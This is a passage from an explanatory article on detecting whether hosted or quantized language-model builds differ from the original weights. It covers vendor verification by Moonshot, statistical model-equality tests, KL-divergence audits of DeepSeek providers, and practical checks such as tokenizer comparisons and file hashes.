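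Anthropic confirmed the selection fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 but couldn't reproduce it in Sonnet 4, where it reversed the change as a precaution. Some complaints may therefore have had other causes. In *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic says it has never intentionally lowered quality because of demand. Outsiders can't check this, but nothing in the technical account involves compressed weights.

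### Different results from companies serving Kimi

Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi models, and other companies sell access to them. After complaints about these services, Moonshot sent 4,000 requests to each one and compared the replies with those from its own service. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* concentrates on tool calls, which are structured requests for another program to do something, such as search the web. Agreement on when to make a call is

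agreement = 2 × calls made by both / (calls by the vendor + calls by Moonshot)

The table gives some of the results for Kimi K2 0905 from November 2025.

| Service | Tool calls | Agreement with Moonshot | Calls in a valid format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 1,274 | 84% on average | 100% |
| Together | 1,266 | at least 80% | 72.0% |
| vLLM | 1,325 | at least 80% | 76.0% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 69.5% | 100% |
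| Nebius | 644 | 50.6% | 84.5% |

Repeated runs of Moonshot's own service agreed only 84 percent of the time because the test used sampling, so Moonshot treated anything above 80 percent as acceptable. Nebius made so few calls that its agreement with Moonshot couldn't have exceeded 67 percent, even if Moonshot had made every one of those calls too. Groq's agreement was also below 80 percent, although all its calls had a valid format, so the agreement and format checks detect different problems.

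None of these figures shows that a vendor compressed the model further. vLLM is serving software, not a vendor, so its low share of valid calls probably has a software cause. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* recommends newer versions of Kimi's chat templates for this reason. Moonshot advises vendors to update their software, correct the labels of earlier tool calls and force the output into a valid format. Moonshot's own service already corrected those labels automatically, so a vendor running the same weights could still get different results.

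Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes a significant part of the odd benchmark scores to wrong decoding settings. Moonshot then found widespread differences between its service and others, and added tests for several possible causes. One test uses long mathematical answers to detect quantization damage that short tests miss. Moonshot has not published how often each cause occurred, and it competes with the vendors it tests.

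### Testing whether a hosted model matches its weights

A statistical test can detect a difference without access to the vendor's computers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect answers to the same prompts from a service and from the published weights. One way to score the similarity of two answers is to count the positions where they have the same token. The test then compares three averages:

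difference = similarity within the service's answers + similarity within the reference answers − 2 × similarity between the two groups

"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" presents a test that compares a group of answers from an API with a group from the original model. It averages the similarity between pairs of answers within each group, adds the two averages, and subtracts twice the average similarity between answers from different groups. If the averages within the groups are 0.60 and 0.62 and the average between them is 0.50, the result is 0.22. It should be close to zero if both groups come from the same distribution. With about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median 77.4 percent chance of detecting the changes the researchers made, such as quantization. In tests in summer 2024, 11 of 31 commercial API endpoints running Llama models had a different distribution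 of answers from the weights Meta released.

The test can't show whether a vendor quantized the model, trained it further or added a watermark. Even different serving software may trigger it. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found large differences between instances of the same model, including from a reputable provider. The test's chance of detecting quantization in smaller models stayed below 20 percent and was usually near 5 percent.

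*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) applied a different classifier to answers that Gao and colleagues had released. The classifier separated 4-bit and 8-bit versions of the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 from the 16-bit version almost perfectly, but did no better than chance on the 8-billion-weight model. This is surprising, since larger models usually change less under quantization. The way the samples were generated could explain it.

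A newer audit, *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), compared services running a DeepSeek model in August 2026. It sent each service 12 fixed prompts, 50 times each, and asked for a single token in reply. After grouping rare replies together, it measured the KL divergence between the reply frequencies and the probabilities from DeepSeek's official service, then subtracted the divergence expected from chance.

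| Service | Corrected KL divergence |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek, official | −0.001 |
| DeepInfra FP8 | 0.119 |
| DigitalOcean | 0.125 |
| Ark | 0.159 |
| Baidu Qianfan | 0.188 |
| StreamLake | 0.295 |
| Aliyun | 0.570 |

All six outside services differed significantly from the official one. The service with an 8-bit format in its name differed least, though not clearly less than DigitalOcean's. A low-precision label is therefore a poor guide to how far a service diverges. Wu and colleagues say they can't identify the cause, which could be another version of the model, different precision or different serving software. The comparison also used only twelve prompts, a narrow sample of what users ask.

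The differences had little detectable relation to accuracy on difficult science questions. DigitalOcean's success rate on computer tasks fell from 82.6 percent on tasks that needed the least interaction with the model to 13.6 percent on those that needed the most. This is weak evidence that divergence caused the failures, because longer tasks are also harder and the researchers ran the two tests at different times.

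*Token Arena* (2026) labels a service "quantized or modified" if its fidelity score falls below 95 out of 100. The score compares the service's token probabilities with those from the model developer's own service. A low score can show that the outputs differ, but it can't establish the cause that the label suggests.

### Checks before relying on a build

A tester should first confirm that the original tokenizer and the converted build produce identical token IDs for the whole prompt as the model receives it, including the chat template and any start token. The text should contain whatever the application will use, such as indented code, numbers, quotation marks and other languages. It should also be fairly long, because if a fault affects 1 percent of tokens at random, a 100-token sample has a 37 percent chance of missing it, while a 1,000-token sample has about a 1 in 23,000 chance.

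The next check is to count token flips on one's own prompts. A 16-bit GGUF file helps separate the causes, because differences between the original and that file come from conversion or the software, while differences between the 16-bit and 4-bit files come from rounding. Running the original twice under normal serving conditions gives a baseline for ordinary numerical variation.

Finally, the task test should use the exact file, template, software and settings that users will get. A short test can catch complete failures. Patodiya's test of 15 easy programming problems took about 30 seconds per build and found all seven broken builds. None of 66 other builds checked more thoroughly was broken. But a 2-bit build of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B passed the same test even though it solved only 10 of 49 other problems, compared with 28 for a 4-bit build. Detecting partial damage requires a larger test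 that compares both models on the same questions, as Singh recommends.

A file's name isn't enough to identify what somebody tested. Singh and colleagues' two Llama-3.2-1B builds had the same format label but different results, while Patodiya found one Phi-3.5 file under several names. Recording a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, avoids both problems. Liu and Tsai also recommend recording the computing environment in which the publisher made the file, because quantizing the same model again can produce slightly different bytes (*What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, 2026). Users of a hosted model have no file to hash, so they have to repeat their tests over time and save the results. A single run could easily have missed Anthropic's faults, which affected only some requests and lasted days or weeks.
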